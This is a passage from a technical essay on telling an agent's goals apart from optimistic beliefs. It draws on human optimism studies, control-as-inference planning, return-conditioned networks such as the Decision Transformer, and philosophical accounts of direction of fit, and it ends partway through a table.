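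The observer could make the outcome controllable, as Drèze's method does with choices. Suppose the agent can take a train to a town where the probability of sun is 0.7. If it takes the train, its unconditional forecast of having sun rises to 0.7, while its forecasts conditional on staying and on going remain accurate. The wish now shows up as a choice part. If the agent stays at home, the observer learns less, because the agent may care about sun but dislike trains.

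**An agent that is wrong about what it controls.** Suppose an agent wants sun and believes that hanging out the washing makes sun more likely. It forecasts sun at 0.6 if it hangs out the washing and 0.4 if it does not, so it hangs out the washing and forecasts 0.6. The true probability is 0.4 either way. An observer who knows that nobody controls the weather sees a tilt of 0.2 in an uncontrollable outcome and correctly concludes that the agent has a biased belief, since the conditional tilt with the washing out is 0.2. But the observer misses the agent's goal, because its choice does not change the true probability of sun and the choice part of the tilt is therefore zero.

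To find the goal, the observer has to use the agent's own view of what its actions achieve:

Σ [b(a) − r(a)] × q(o | a).

This agent forecasts sun at 0.6, while a random chooser with the same beliefs would forecast it at 0.5, so the sum is 0.1. We can identify the agent's goal from its own probabilities and the mistake in its beliefs from the true probabilities.

The opposite mistake hides a goal. An agent that does not know what the switch does might forecast warmth at 0.55 whether the heater is on or off. Even if it wants warmth, it has no reason to turn the heater on, and its unconditional forecast is the same as the outsider's, so the simple test shows nothing. The sharper test shows conditional tilts of −0.25 with the heater on and 0.25 with it off, so the observer learns that the agent misunderstands the heater but not that it wants to be warm.

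**An accurate prediction of one's own success.** The agent that turns on the heater and forecasts warmth at 0.8 is right, but an observer who knows only that houses in the area are warm 55% of the time might call it too optimistic. Its conditional forecasts show that it isn't, but the observer should also check whether it turns on the heater as often as it expects to. Suppose an agent expects always to turn the heater on but forgets half the time. Its conditional forecasts are accurate, but its unconditional forecast is 0.8 and its room is warm only 55% of the time. The sharper test would pass this agent as unbiased, although it has a false belief about its own behaviour.

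If c(a) is how often the agent actually takes each action, the choice part splits into

Σ [b(a) − c(a)] × p(o | a) + Σ [c(a) − r(a)] × p(o | a).

The first sum is the agent's error about its own behaviour, and the second is the effect of what it actually does. They are 0.25 and 0 for the forgetful agent, and 0 and 0.25 for the reliable agent.

Broekens and Baarslag call a similar assumption action optimism. Agents with this optimism assumed that they would take the best available action, but averaged correctly over its possible outcomes. These agents did not take up gambling, and Broekens and Baarslag regard this kind of optimism as healthy. In one task, the program moved the agents at random, so the assumption was false. The assumption did not change what the agents earned, but early in learning it raised the quantity representing joy and lowered those representing fear and distress.

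### Optimism and perceived control in people

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people are more optimistic about events they think they can control. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how much their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from those of their classmates. On average, the students rated their chances as above average for good events, such as owning a home, and below average for bad ones. An event's perceived controllability helped predict the size of this difference. A separate group of participants rated controllability, as Harris, de Molière and colleagues note in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017).

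Many later studies have found the same relationship. *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control showed more optimistic bias. The relationship varied with participants' nationality, student status and risk level, and with how the researchers measured the bias. An earlier version of the analysis, with 21 studies, gave a correlation of 0.49 (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*), which would mean that perceived control accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the bias. In *Comparative optimism in the spontaneous generation of future life events* (Hoorens, Smits and Shepperd, 2008), participants came up with possible events in their own future and in the average person's. They listed more desirable and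 fewer undesirable events for themselves, and this difference was larger for controllable events.

The simple test would classify much of the human optimism in these results as goals, since the shift is greatest where people think they have control. But the studies compare people's estimates of their own chances with their estimates for an average person, which doesn't measure a tilt. The average person corresponds to the outsider in the heater example. As Harris and colleagues point out, the average person's risk of lung cancer is an average over smokers and non-smokers. A non-smoker who puts her risk below average is usually right, just as the agent that turns on the heater is right to expect a warmer room than average.

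This does not yet explain why a whole group would rate itself better than average. Harris and colleagues show how accurate people can produce this result on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Their example is people who know whether they will get lung cancer, but the same arithmetic applies when people control their risk. Suppose a disease strikes everyone who skips a vaccine and nobody who has it, and 6 people in 100 skip it. The average risk is 6%. The 94 vaccinated people circle −1 and the other six circle +3, so the average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76. The group looks optimistic although everyone is right about their own risk. The average would be 0 only if the six could each circle nearly 16. If the disease struck at random, everyone would circle 0.

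Small samples make this worse because they tend to contain too few members of a rare group. If a sample of 100 contained only five unvaccinated people, the average would be −0.80.

Errors about how common an event is can have the same effect. People tend to overestimate the frequency of rare events, since there is more room for error above a small probability than below it. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, but everyone thinks it affects 10%. Everyone has taken a test that is positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and for 20% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, people who test positive put their own risk at about 31%, and people who test negative put it at about 3%. Since 23% of people actually test positive, the average estimate is about 9%. Researchers would call the group optimistic because this is below the 10% its members assume for the average person. But the group's average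 risk is really 5%, so its members overestimate their risk on average and are pessimists in terms of tilt.

These mechanisms should make people look pessimistic about very good events, which are also rare, whereas real optimism should make people expect them. Harris and colleagues tested this by adapting Weinstein's study to include a larger number of rare good events. They asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to compare their chances with those of the average female student for 40 events, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average answer was −0.32 for bad events, which looks like optimism, and −0.46 for good events, which looks like pessimism. The students thought they were less likely than average to marry a millionaire and more likely to own a home.

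Perceived frequency explained 58.4% of the variation between events in this study. Controllability added 6%, and its interaction with desirability another 4%. Desirability had no significant effect of its own. Harris and colleagues expected controllability to matter even among unbiased people, because control gives people information about how their own risk differs from the average. Across five studies, they found no optimism once they allowed for the statistical effects. The regression covered only 40 events and students from one university, so it could have missed a small effect of desirability. But it shows that the older comparisons are weak evidence of biased beliefs.

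Another explanation is that people are partly wrong about others. On the egocentrism account, people consider how they will use their own control over an event but give too little weight to other people doing the same. Harris and colleagues discuss this account but do not test it separately. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that, in the few studies that collected separate estimates for oneself and for others, people who perceived less control gave higher estimates of their own risk, while the effect on estimates of others' risk was weaker or absent. So perceived control seems to change forecasts about oneself. But they also report that studies with objective data on risk suggest that the bias comes more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own.

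People can also be optimistic about outcomes they hardly influence. Dricu, Bührer and colleagues (2018), in *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, cite studies in which sports fans overestimated their team's chances and voters overestimated their candidate's. They then asked people to forecast events in the lives of four fictional characters, balancing the events for controllability, frequency, emotional intensity and personal experience. Participants expected more good events than bad ones for a character from their own group, and more bad than good for the character furthest from that group. The simple test would classify a fan's inflated forecast as a biased belief, which seems right. But if the fan overestimates the team's chances because he wants it to win, as in theories of wishful thinking, then his desire has changed his forecast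 without changing what he does.

### The illusion of control

Lotteries offer a cleaner test of exaggerated efficacy because the objective probability is known. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as expecting a higher probability of personal success than the objective probability warrants. Langer predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice and competition, would make people too confident in games of chance. In one study, people cut cards against a confident or a nervous competitor. In another, an experimenter sold lottery tickets in workplaces, letting some buyers choose their tickets and handing tickets to others. Before the draw, buyers who had chosen their tickets wanted nearly 4.5 times as much to resell them as buyers who had been handed theirs, according to *Deployment of Personal Luck*.

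Under the sharper test, a buyer who thinks a ticket is more likely to win because she chose it has a conditional tilt. But her resale price does not establish that she thinks so, because she may also value the ticket out of fondness for the number she picked, or because she expects to regret selling it if it wins.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis, reports a moderate to large average effect size of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75) across studies that produced and defined the illusion in different ways. But according to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments in 1995 to replicate the findings of Langer and of another group, and none succeeded.

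The strongest evidence against the claim about choice comes from *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021), which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it actually made that outcome more likely. Where an effect appeared, it reflected people's existing belief that the options differed. For example, a person who thinks some lottery tickets are luckier than others will feel more confident after choosing one. Her belief that she can choose well follows from her mistaken belief about the tickets.

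The human studies therefore undermine one of the simple test's two verdicts, that a favourable forecast reflects a goal. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite a 1993 study in which McKenna compared people's estimates of their risk of a car accident after a tyre blowout, which a driver can do little about, and on a sharp bend. Suppose that a driver's forecast is accurate for the blowout and unusually favourable for the bend. The simple test would count this as a goal. But he may be overrating his skill, overestimating how carefully he will drive, or judging his risk correctly because he is a careful driver. To tell these apart, we would have to ask him for his risk on the bend if he drives carefully and if he doesn't, and how often he will drive carefully, then compare his answers with the accident figures and his actual driving. If his forecast for the blowout were also too favourable, the simple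 test would count this as a biased belief, and it would be right unless wanting to be safe had distorted the forecast.

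## Agents that count luck as something they control

The controllability test assumes that a goal changes an agent's forecasts only by changing what the agent does. This assumption fails for one well-known planning method, in which the agent supposes it will succeed and then infers what probably led to the success. Success often takes luck as well as good choices, so the agent infers both, and its forecasts become too optimistic even about things it cannot influence.

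The method is an exact form of control as inference, the framework that Millidge and colleagues compare with active inference. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives the method, shows where it goes wrong and corrects it.

### Planning by assuming success

The agent starts with an accurate model of the world, p(s' | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s' after action *a* in state *s*. Levine adds a variable O to every time step, equal to 1 if the step goes well and 0 if it does not. The reward r sets the probability that it goes well:

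p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the agent's choices. For the heater agent, which weights a warm room over a cold one by 4 to 1, warmth can have a reward of 0 and cold a reward of −ln 4, or about −1.39. A warm room then always counts as a success, and a cold one does with probability 1/4. Sun and rain work the same way.

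The agent now supposes that every step goes well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions, given success, is proportional to

[ p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The part in brackets is the probability that the world produces this sequence, and the rest increases with the sequence's reward. If every action has only one possible result, the bracketed part is the same for all feasible sequences, so the agent ranks them by reward. If chance plays a role, a sequence can rank highly because of a lucky event, which raises its score in the same way a good choice does.

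To decide what to do now, the agent works backwards from the end. Let β(s, a) be the probability that everything goes well from here on if it takes action *a* in state *s*. This is the probability that the present step goes well, multiplied by the average probability that the rest does:

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s' | s, a) × β(s').

If Q(s, a) is the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) the logarithm of β(s), this becomes

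Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s') ].

Ordinary planning uses r(s, a) + E[V(s')], the reward plus the average value of the next state. Levine's formula exponentiates the values before averaging, so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. He describes the result as optimistic and warns that it makes an agent seek risk.

The effect can be very large. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the other always gives 10. The gamble is worth 1 on average, but Levine's formula values it at log(0.01 × e¹⁰⁰ + 0.99), or about 95.4, so the agent takes it. Dividing all the rewards by 100 reverses the choice, since the gamble is then worth about 0.017 under the formula and the safe action 0.1. An ordinary planner would choose the safe action in both cases. The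 larger the rewards, the closer the formula comes to counting only the best possible outcome, which is the rule Broekens and Baarslag gave their gambling agents.

The optimism has a simple source. When the agent conditions on success, it revises its view of how the world responds to its actions as well as its view of what it will do. After an action, the probability of the next state becomes

p(s' | s, a, success) = p(s' | s, a) × exp V(s') / E[ exp V(s') ].

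States that tend to lead to good outcomes become more probable. Levine explains this as the behavior of an agent that assumes it has some control over the world's dynamics and is penalized for departing from the true ones.

### The heater agent after conditioning on success

Suppose that before it plans, the heater agent is equally likely to turn the heater on or leave it off. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of heater setting and room state by the chance that the combination counts as a success.

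| Heater and room | Probability before planning | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.40 | 1 | 0.400 |
| On, cold | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.025 |
| Off, warm | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 |
| Off, cold | 0.35 | 1/4 | 0.0875 |

The products add up to 0.6625. The two rows with the heater on add up to 0.425, so the agent turns the heater on with probability 0.425/0.6625, or 0.64. This matches the active inference agent's 0.64 only by coincidence, since that figure came from a different formula. The two warm rows add up to 0.55, so the agent forecasts warmth with probability 0.55/0.6625, or 0.83. The agent can treat the weather separately because it is independent of the heater. Sun has 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and rain has 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, so the agent forecasts sun with probability 0.4/0.55, or 0.73.

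This agent has a goal and an accurate model of the weather, yet it assigns sun a probability of 0.73, the same as the agent whose beliefs inflated the odds of every good outcome fourfold. Their action-conditional forecasts also match exactly, at 0.94 with the heater on and 0.63 with it off. The agent would therefore appear to have a biased belief under both the simple and the sharper test. It expects an 83% chance of a warm room, but its own policy makes the room warm only 62% of the time. Its unconditional forecast for warmth is tilted by 0.28, of which 0.21 comes from belief and 0.07 from its choices.

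Levine's correction forbids the agent to revise the dynamics. It may vary its policy, but every forecast has to use the true p(s' | s, a). Among the distributions that meet this condition, the agent looks for the one closest to the success-conditioned distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search turns out to maximise the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The backward formula becomes

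Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s') ],

and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a).

With the heater on, the room is cold two times in ten, so Q is 0.2 × −1.39, or −0.28. With the heater off, Q is 0.7 × −1.39, or −0.97. The difference of 0.69 gives odds of 2 to 1, so the agent turns the heater on with probability 0.67. Its forecast for warmth is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.63, which matches how often the room will be warm. Its forecast for sun is 0.4.

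| Agent | Turns heater on | Warm, heater on | Warm, heater off | Warm, no action stated | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions exactly on success | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Keeps the true dynamics | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The gap between the two agents' forecasts grows with the strength of their preferences. If both agents weighted good outcomes by 16 to 1, the one that conditions exactly would forecast sun at 0.91. The corrected agent would turn the heater on 80% of the time and still forecast sun at 0.4.

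The distorted numbers come from exact Bayesian inference. The fix replaces it with an approximation, which Levine admits is "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the original framework. If someone learned only that the day had gone well for the agent, 0.73 would be the correct probability that it had been sunny, so Bayes' rule is not at fault. The error is using this number as a forecast, because supposing that the day will go well gives the agent no evidence that it will.

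### Two forecasts in one agent

Millidge and colleagues contrast control as inference, which has an unbiased model, with active inference, which has a biased one. This contrast holds for the heater agent's forecasts only with Levine's correction. The formula Millidge and colleagues give for control as inference contains a term, the state divergence, for the difference between the states the agent expects and the states its dynamics model predicts. They remove the term by assuming that the two are the same, so that the agent believes it can affect the dynamics only through its actions. Without this assumption, they write, the agent believes it can alter the dynamics "arbitrarily" and becomes risk-seeking. Levine's account, with its penalty, fits the heater agent better, since conditioning raised the agent's forecast for sun to 0.73 and not to 1.

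An agent that conditions exactly on success therefore assigns sun a probability of 0.4 in its weather model and 0.73 in its plan. An observer would find a large bias toward sun in the plan but none in the weather model. Millidge and colleagues' contrast suggests looking for the 0.4, because an agent whose world model is itself biased might not have it anywhere.

An observer who can read only the plan can still test whether the 0.73 forecast for sun comes from the agent's wish or from bad data about the weather, by changing what the agent wants. If the agent becomes indifferent to the weather, the forecast falls to 0.4. If it comes to prefer rain by 4 to 1, the forecast falls to 0.14. An optimistic belief that came from bad data would stay at 0.73 throughout. In the last section, the accurate agent's wish for sun didn't show in its forecasts, because the agent had no way to act on it. Here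 the observer can measure the wish by dividing the agent's odds of sun, 8 to 3, by the true odds, 2 to 3, which gives the 4 to 1 weighting.

This experiment would not distinguish the agent from a wishful thinker, whose desires also raise its forecasts. We can distinguish the two only if the agent still has the accurate forecast and uses it for other purposes, such as answering a question about the weather when nothing is at stake.

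Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference in which a biased likelihood makes the agent overrate how probable good observations are in each state. When the agent can observe the state fully, and the biased likelihood equals Levine's probability of success, the variant has exactly the same objective as control as inference. The same factor can then be described as either a goal or a biased belief about observations. Millidge and colleagues note that the second description has a drawback, because an agent that uses its observation model to store what it wants has no accurate model of what it is likely to observe.

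*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) identifies the same problem as Levine. Conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories in which chance events bring the goal about, even if the agent's control makes this unlikely.

There is also another way to remove the tilt. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) puts the probability distribution over whole policies. In a single choice between options with random rewards, this method gives the same choice probabilities as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, unlike conditioning on success. The heater is such a choice, so inferring a policy also gives 0.67. The two methods differ when the agent can return to a state, because an agent that has inferred one fixed policy repeats its earlier choice there, while an agent trained with the entropy bonus draws a new one.

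Some designers build in this tilt toward optimism on purpose. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among slot machines whose hidden states keep changing. The agent gives extra weight to hidden states that would make its future go well, and it prefers machines that might be in them. This makes it explore without a separate bonus for curiosity. For example, one machine might always pay 0.5, while another is equally likely to be a bad machine that always pays 0 or a good one that always pays 1. Averaging the exponentials of the payoffs and then taking the logarithm values the second machine at 0.62, so the agent tries it and finds out which kind it is. The formula would also give 0.62 to a machine that tossed a fair coin on every pull, even though the agent would have nothing to learn by trying it.

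Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare active inference with another agent that is optimistic by design. Real rewards in its world never exceed 1, but it starts by assuming that untried actions may lead to an imaginary state with a reward above 1. It becomes less optimistic about an action as it gains experience of that action. Early in training, the controllability test would correctly find a biased belief in this agent, although its designers added the bias to help it pursue its goal better.

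### Networks trained to repeat lucky episodes

Levine's planner has an explicit model of the world, which most trained networks lack. But a common way of training networks to choose actions also conditions on success. Researchers record many episodes of an agent's behaviour, label each with its return (the total reward earned), and train a network to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return. They then give the network a high return as input, and it outputs the actions that tended to come before high returns in the recordings.

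The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the same type of network as GPT language models and treats an episode as a sequence of returns, states and actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it clones actions from the data, conditioned on the return the user wants, whereas most reinforcement learning estimates how valuable states are. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally ask for a return above the theoretical maximum to push the network towards better episodes, though asking for too much or too little worsens performance.

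An ideal network of this kind follows Bayes' rule. If b(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action *a* in state *s*, then

π(a | s, R) ∝ b(a | s) × P(R | s, a).

Here π(a | s, R) is the probability that the network takes action *a* when the user asks for return R. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a closely related method, in which the network imitates the episodes that ended in success. It describes this method as a single update of the recorded policy by Bayes' rule. Unlike control as inference, the update conditions on an all-or-nothing event.

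The update often helps. In the heater example, if the recorded agent chose at random, the heater was on in 73% of its warm rooms. A network that imitates the warm episodes will turn on the heater 73% of the time, and its room will be warm about 66% of the time, compared with 55% for the recorded agent. But because of the factor b(a | s), the network also copies the recorded agent's habits, and because of P(R | s, a), it credits actions for luck.

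Yang and colleagues isolate the problem with two slot machines. The good one pays with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, and the recorded agent plays the good one only with probability p. If p is 0.1, then in 1,000 plays the agent would typically play the good machine 100 times and win 90, and play the bad machine 900 times and also win 90. Half the wins come from each machine, so a network that imitates the winning plays chooses the machines equally often. It wins 50% of the time, which is better than the recorded agent's 18% but far below the 90% it would win by always playing the good machine. They ran this experiment with 1,000 samples and values of p from 0.1 to 0.5, and return conditioning always left the network indifferent between the machines.

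Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a gambling game with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The training data came from an agent that chose at random. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 came from this gamble. A network asked for a return of 1 will gamble a third of the time and earn 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17, on average. More data cannot help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

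Paster and colleagues also prove that a network trained by this kind of imitation can consistently achieve the outcome it is asked for if and only if the outcome carries no information about chance events. Learning the outcome must not change the probability of each next state, given what the agent has done so far. This is nearly the same condition as the sharper controllability test. Conditioning on an outcome is safe if it leaves every action-conditional forecast at its true value. Learning that a room is warm breaks this condition, because it raises the forecast for warmth with the heater on from 0.8 to 1.

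Their remedy, a method called ESPER, groups the recorded episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict how chance events turned out. They then replace each episode's return with the average return of its group and train the network on these averages. A lucky win at the gamble no longer counts as 1, because it is averaged with the losses in its group. They tested ESPER against a Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of actions. The highest possible score in each game is 1, and the table shows the best average score each method reached.

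| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, opponent sometimes errs | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is doubtful. The average return is 0.8 in the paper's table but at most 0.2 in its text, equivalent to winning 60% of games. If 0.8 is correct, imitating high returns beat estimating values in this game. The other two rows agree with the text. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, training the return-conditioned network on all 5 million recorded frames did not improve it over training on 5% of them.

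Yang and colleagues' remedy also separates actions from luck. Their network conditions on a learned summary z of the future, and they penalise z for containing information about any reward or next state that the agent's past and present actions do not already provide. At the start of an episode, the system samples many values of z, estimates the average return that follows each, and acts on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that if training is perfect and the data match the environment, this estimate equals the return the network will actually achieve. They criticise ESPER for ignoring randomness in rewards and for merging two very different behaviours whenever their average returns are the same.

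With the slot machines, their method came close to the best possible result at every value of p. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player may slip sideways. They used 100 recorded episodes and replaced some of the player's actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, their method did about as well as the Decision Transformer. At 70%, the Decision Transformer did little better than copying the recordings without regard to return, while the new method still performed reasonably. In simulated robot tasks with added noise, the new method generally beat the Decision Transformer, and by more on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

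These experiments date from 2022 and used small networks and simple games, but their main conclusion has held up in theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that conditioning on high returns makes a Decision Transformer gamble in a simple game even with infinite data. It also cites a 2022 proof that return conditioning finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. These conditions are stricter than those for value-based planning. Larger networks cannot remove the failure, because it comes from what they are trained to imitate.

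### Reading a failed test

If an agent conditions exactly on success, failing the controllability test is evidence of a goal. The agent's model of the weather is accurate, and its forecast of 0.73 for sun is too high only because it wants sun and assumes it will get what it wants. The test classifies this as a biased belief, which describes the forecast correctly but gets the cause wrong. More data about the weather would not lower the forecast, since the agent already has the right data.

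A return-conditioned network is harder to classify because it outputs actions rather than forecasts, so an observer can't apply the test directly. The nearest thing to a goal is the return the user types in. With the same weights, a network trained on the slot machines will play both machines equally if the user asks for a win, and will almost always play the bad one if the user asks for a loss.

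Yet the network contains information about luck. In the recordings, the good machine produced 10 of the 820 losses, so an ideal network asked for a loss will play that machine about 1.2% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 81. Asked for a win, it will play the good machine at odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule then implies that the good machine's odds of winning are 81 times the bad machine's, which is correct, since they are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. An observer who also knew that 18% of the recorded plays were wins could recover the machines' win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 exactly. Together, the network's answers to the two requests contain what it would need to form an accurate belief, but it uses only one of them when it acts. It would therefore be misleading to say that the network believes the machines are equally good, although it plays as if they were.

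If a network has learned only the planner's final forecast, there may be no fact about whether it has an optimistic belief or a preference. Suppose a network learns to output the planner's forecast for sun, 0.73, without learning how the planner arrived at it. The forecast could reflect a true belief of 0.4 and a weighting of 4 to 1, or a belief of 0.73 and no preference at all. If the network takes the weighting as an input, an observer can vary it and tell these cases apart. If it does not, the network may be like Ada's and Ben's, which could bet well without storing a separate belief or preference.

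## The update-resistance test

Even when an observer cannot change an agent's goals, they may be able to change the evidence it receives and see whether one of its states changes in response. A belief should change when the evidence contradicts it, whereas a goal should persist.

The test comes from the idea of direction of fit, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated in 1957 with a shopper and a detective. The shopper has a list, and the detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list works like a goal and the record like a belief. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

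In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith turned this into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. According to Smith, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence" when the person's perception represents p as false. A desire that p usually survives such a perception, and it disposes the person to make p true. Someone who believes that it is sunny will stop believing it on seeing rain through the window, but someone who wants sun will go on wanting it and may take the train to a sunnier town.

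### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Sobel and Copp describe people whose beliefs do not behave as Smith predicts. Fred remains sure that it will not rain, even though he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole believes in God, even though she admits that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. If Smith's formula defined belief, all three would count as wishing rather than believing.

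Desires can also fail to last. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but she changes teams whenever hers starts losing. One could reply that she really wants to support a winner. Sobel and Copp answer that she can only do this by wanting a particular team to win, and that this desire disappears when the team loses. Smith suggests elsewhere that people's desires show up in their willingness to buy lottery tickets for what they want. But Sue wants her team to beat its opponents, which a lottery can't offer as a prize.

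Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds that someone standing in a high place can believe they are about to fall while seeing that the floor is solid. He also cites Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their health better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier by outside measures. Sen suggests that the women had adjusted to less health care, and Law concludes that they had stopped desiring good health care because they knew they would not get it.

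Smith could reply that he only claims beliefs *tend* to give way. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, even though a lump stays whole in water already saturated with sugar. Law replies that, for some beliefs, we have no reason to think they have this tendency at all. For example, a teacher draws two lines of equal length on the board, measures them, and adds the arrowheads that make one line look longer. The lines now look unequal to her, but she has no inclination to believe they are.

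Her belief resists a perception but not the evidence, because she has just measured the lines. Law accepts that beliefs should follow the evidence as a whole. The observer should therefore ask how strong the contrary evidence is compared with the evidence the agent already has. This comparison also covers Fred, if he has seen clouds like these pass over many times. It doesn't cover Jim, since no number of surprising observations should change his mind about arithmetic.

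### Checking that the agent has taken in the evidence

Sobel and Copp's deeper objection is about the contrary perception itself. If someone perceives *that* the road is wet, she believes that it is wet. Defining belief by its response to this kind of perceiving would be circular, because it would explain beliefs by how they respond to other beliefs. Smith avoids the circle by writing of a perception *with the content* that not p, which a person can have without believing that not p. But such a perception may not remove the belief that p. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

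Sobel and Copp consider two ways to define the contrary state. It might be a perception that the person treats as evidence, but treating something as evidence is already a belief. Or it might be any state with the content that not p. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to eliminate an intention to visit, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to eliminate the desire to see it. Neither that intention nor that desire is a belief. Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor, although beliefs and desires may still differ in a wider range of roles, such as the inferences people draw from them.

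The circularity is a serious problem for a definition, but less so for an observer who only wants to classify one agent's states. Suppose the observer shows an agent a record of 100 days, 40 of them sunny, and the agent still forecasts sun with probability 0.76. The observer can ask how many days were sunny and whether the record is reliable. If the agent answers "40" and "yes", it has taken in the evidence. If it thinks the record is a forgery, the observer can't tell from its forecast whether the state is a belief or a goal.

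This check relies on the agent's other beliefs, which seems acceptable if most of them respond to evidence. Brown (2023) describes a view of this kind in *Group belief and direction of fit*, a paper on whether governments and companies have beliefs. On this view, an agent has beliefs if its system of states is mostly sensitive to evidence, so one stubborn belief like Fred's does not disqualify it.

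### What beliefs ought to do

Another reply to the counterexamples is that direction of fit depends on what someone in a given state ought to do. Fred's state is a belief because he ought to change his mind when he sees the clouds, even if he never does. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, holds that beliefs are states we have reason to change in light of the world, whereas desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of a desire that P as a state that, if P is not the case, gives its holder "a subjective reason to make P the case".

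Sobel and Copp objected that an earlier account of this kind gets the explanation backwards. A murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. In the same way, they think, people ought to revise beliefs in the face of evidence because of what beliefs are, so the requirement cannot be what makes a state a belief. Gregory claims that his view avoids two of their objections.

Even if a normative account is the right definition, it doesn't give the observer a way to find out which norm applies to a quantity in a network. A quantity that persists against the evidence could be a goal, or a belief that the network ought to have revised.

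Law also argues that both kinds of norm can apply to one state. If someone promises you a fortune for believing that there are pixies on the wall beside you, and you manage to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to give up the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it. Similarly, if training rewarded a network for a false belief, the belief could persist despite the evidence without being a goal.

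Some states persist because nobody is supposed to revise them. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, points out that assumptions and fantasies represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, but a person need not give them up just because they are false. He concludes that whether we should revise an attitude depends on its aim rather than its direction of fit. The planner in the last section made such an assumption about its own success. Weather data cannot lower its forecast of 0.73 for sun, so the update-resistance test would classify the forecast as a goal, even though it results from an assumption.

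### How much evidence is enough

In a place where the sun shines on 40% of days, two agents both forecast an 80% chance of sun but hold this belief with different precision. We can describe each belief with a Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a rate using two numbers that work like counts of past sunny and rainy days. Beta(8,2) corresponds to 8 sunny days and 2 rainy ones, and Beta(800,200) to 800 sunny days and 200 rainy ones. Each new day adds one to the matching count, and the forecast is the share of sunny days in the total.

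A third agent already knows that the rate is 0.4, but it values a dollar four times as much in sun as in rain. It believes the odds of sun are 2 to 3, so it bets as though they were 8 to 3, a probability of 0.73. The table shows how each agent would bet, assuming that exactly 40% of the new days are sunny and that the first two agents value money equally in all weather.

| Agent | At the start | After 20 days | After 100 days |
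|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8,2) belief | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Beta(800,200) belief | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
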